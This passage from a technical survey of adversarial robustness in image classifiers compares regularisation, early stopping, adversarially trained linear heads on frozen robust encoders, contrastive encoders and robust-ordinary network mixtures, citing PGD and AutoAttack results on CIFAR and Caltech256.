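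In theory, a penalty on the squared weights can improve robust accuracy too. If the head minimises squared error plus this penalty, with strength τ, and the features have independent noise, its weights have the same ratio as in Kumano's formula for the best robust head under an l2 attack. Such an attack can move the features equally far in every direction. In the earlier example of Kumano's formula, setting τ = 1 would raise accuracy under attack from 1.4% to 69.1%.

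But in the two-feature model, both features have the same noise, so the penalty shrinks both weights by the same factor and changes no predictions. The second feature keeps the same relative influence, even though an attack can shift it four times as far as the first. RFI removes some directions completely instead of shrinking them gradually, but like the penalty, it doesn't measure how far an attack can move each feature.

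Stopping training early is a third way to hold back directions in which the features vary little. Singh and colleagues show that if gradient descent starts from zero and minimises squared error, the head's weight along u_i after t steps is

1 − (1 − η·λ_i)^t

of its final value, where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, fifty steps bring the weight to 99% of its final value for a direction with λ = 1, but only to 5% for one with λ = 0.01.

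### Training the head on attacked images

Adversarial training of the head accounts for how far each feature can move, because the attack goes through the encoder. The table compares the two kinds of head that Hua and colleagues trained on frozen robust transformers. The attacks in head training and in the ten-step PGD test had an l∞ limit of 8/255, twice the radius used to train the encoders.

| Encoder | Task | Clean, clean-trained head | Clean, adversarially trained head | PGD, clean-trained head | PGD, adversarially trained head |
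|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | CIFAR-10 | 89.57 | 84.42 | 19.87 | 35.81 |
| ViT-B | Caltech256 | 82.85 | 79.35 | 32.72 | 48.22 |
| Swin-B | CIFAR-10 | 90.33 | 84.16 | 21.91 | 37.30 |
| Swin-B | Caltech256 | 85.01 | 81.79 | 47.10 | 54.47 |

Adversarial training of the head lowered clean accuracy by three to six points and raised robust accuracy by seven to sixteen. The choice of head matters much more here than in Luo and colleagues' experiment, where the two heads differed by about one point on each measure.

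PGD seems to overstate the robustness of these heads. The adversarially trained Swin-B head for CIFAR-10 has 37.30% accuracy under PGD but only 26.6% under AutoAttack at the same limit. When Hua and colleagues adversarially trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 instead, the drop was much smaller, from 59.12% under PGD to 54.9% under AutoAttack. They give no AutoAttack results for the clean-trained heads, so the true difference between the two kinds of head could be larger or smaller than the one in the table.

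Training the whole network also gave higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, at 93.02%. On photographs of dog breeds, however, training only the head gave 91.55% clean accuracy and 73.5% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 65.85% and 42.5% for training the whole network. Full training apparently damaged features learned from ImageNet that were already good for this task.

A random head may cause some of this damage, because the encoder's gradients pass through it. Hua and colleagues therefore proposed robust linear initialisation, which adversarially trains the head on the frozen encoder before adversarially training the whole network. Averaged over five data sets, this raised the fully trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.3% to 57.0%. Much of the gain came from the dog breeds, where the head alone reached 73.5% and the second stage did not improve on it. On CIFAR-10, the gain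 was only 1.4 points.

Starting from a clean-trained head gives part of the benefit of starting from an adversarially trained one. On Caltech256, full training reached 49.13% accuracy under PGD from a random head, 52.85% from a clean-trained head, and 55.42% from an adversarially trained head.

The attacks, rather than the weight updates, make adversarial training of a head slow. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (Zhao and Bagchi, 2025) compared heads trained with seven-step PGD and with a one-step attack. On Caltech256, the one-step attack cut training time for a Swin-B head from 719 minutes to 140. Over five data sets at 8/255, the one-step heads were on average 1.5 points less accurate under PGD and 0.9 points more accurate on clean images. Under AutoAttack, on 1,000 images each of dogs and flowers, the two kinds of head differed by at most 1.5 points,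 and neither was consistently better.

One-step attacks can ruin the training of a whole network, but Zhao and Bagchi never saw this happen to a linear head, even at 32/255. They suggest that the frozen encoder prevents it by limiting how much the features can change.

Zhao and Bagchi also varied the attack used to train the head, which comes close to the comparison with a smaller radius. On Caltech256, heads trained with PGD at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 had clean accuracies of 87.14%, 86.80% and 85.76%, so weakening the head's attack from 8/255 to 2/255 recovered only 1.4 points. The heads' robust accuracies were 80.17%, 71.41% and 53.43%, but they appear to have tested each head with the attack size used to train it. Testing all three with the same attack would show the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for a fixed encoder. Adding encoders trained at several radii would show whether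 changing only the head is ever the better choice.

### Encoders that learn by comparing images

How the head is trained can matter even more for encoders trained without labels. On Ghofrani and Jamshidi's robust SimCLR encoder, a head trained on clean examples was much less robust than one trained adversarially.

*Robustness through Cognitive Dissociation Mitigation in Contrastive Adversarial Training* reports the opposite result for robustness. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 encoder to give similar features to altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image, an attacked copy, and other images of the same class. Unlike SimCLR, this method uses labels. In every epoch, they retrained a temporary linear head on attacked images so that it could produce useful attacks as the encoder changed. After training the encoder, they froze it and trained a final head.

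| Final head | Clean accuracy | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-trained | 92.4% | 60.4% | 48.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 81.9% | 50.7% | 36.5% |

The clean-trained head is better on all three measures. This is surprising because training a linear head on a frozen encoder is a convex problem, so adversarial training with an exact attack should find the head with the lowest loss on attacked training images. The experimenters may not have trained the adversarially trained head for long enough, or the PGD attack may have failed against the clean-trained head.

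There is some evidence that the attack was weak. In the same tests, an encoder trained by comparing only clean images had 18.3% accuracy at 8/255, while an ordinary network had 0%. The clean-trained head still had 60.03% accuracy after 100 PGD steps, but extra steps don't help when the gradients vanish. Testing both heads with AutoAttack would be much more informative. Without that test, the result is weak evidence that clean training is better for robustness on such encoders.

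### Mixing two whole networks

All these methods are limited to the information in one robust encoder, and in Carletti and colleagues' experiments most of the lost clean accuracy stayed lost with a new linear head. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, avoided this limit by combining a robust network with an ordinary one. In the simplest version, the combined probabilities are

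α·p + (1 − α)·q,

where p contains the robust network's class probabilities and q the ordinary network's.

Suppose α = 0.8 and, in the worst case, an attack makes the ordinary network completely certain of a wrong class. The combined prediction is still right if the robust network's probability for the correct class exceeds its probability for every other class by more than 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. For example, if the robust network gives 0.6 to the correct class and 0.3 to the wrong one, the combined probabilities are 0.48 and 0.44. If the robust network narrowly misclassifies a clean image, a confident ordinary network can correct the mistake.

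The method therefore works best when the robust network is more confident in its correct predictions than in its mistakes. Bai and colleagues consider this difference key to the improvement. Mixing probabilities also limits the ordinary network's influence, whereas one very large score could dominate a blend of raw scores.

In a more complex version, another network checks each image for signs of an attack and adjusts α accordingly. On CIFAR-100, this system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-100 network in Singh and colleagues' AutoAttack tests had almost the same robust accuracy, 38.83%, but only 72.58% clean accuracy. To match the mixture, training that network at a smaller radius would have to raise its clean accuracy by more than twelve points while barely reducing its robustness, which seems unlikely.

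The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the mixture runs several networks on each image and its ordinary network can benefit from pretraining on much larger data sets. Bai and colleagues found that the network that adjusts α was robust to the types of attack it was trained on, but a new type might still fool it.
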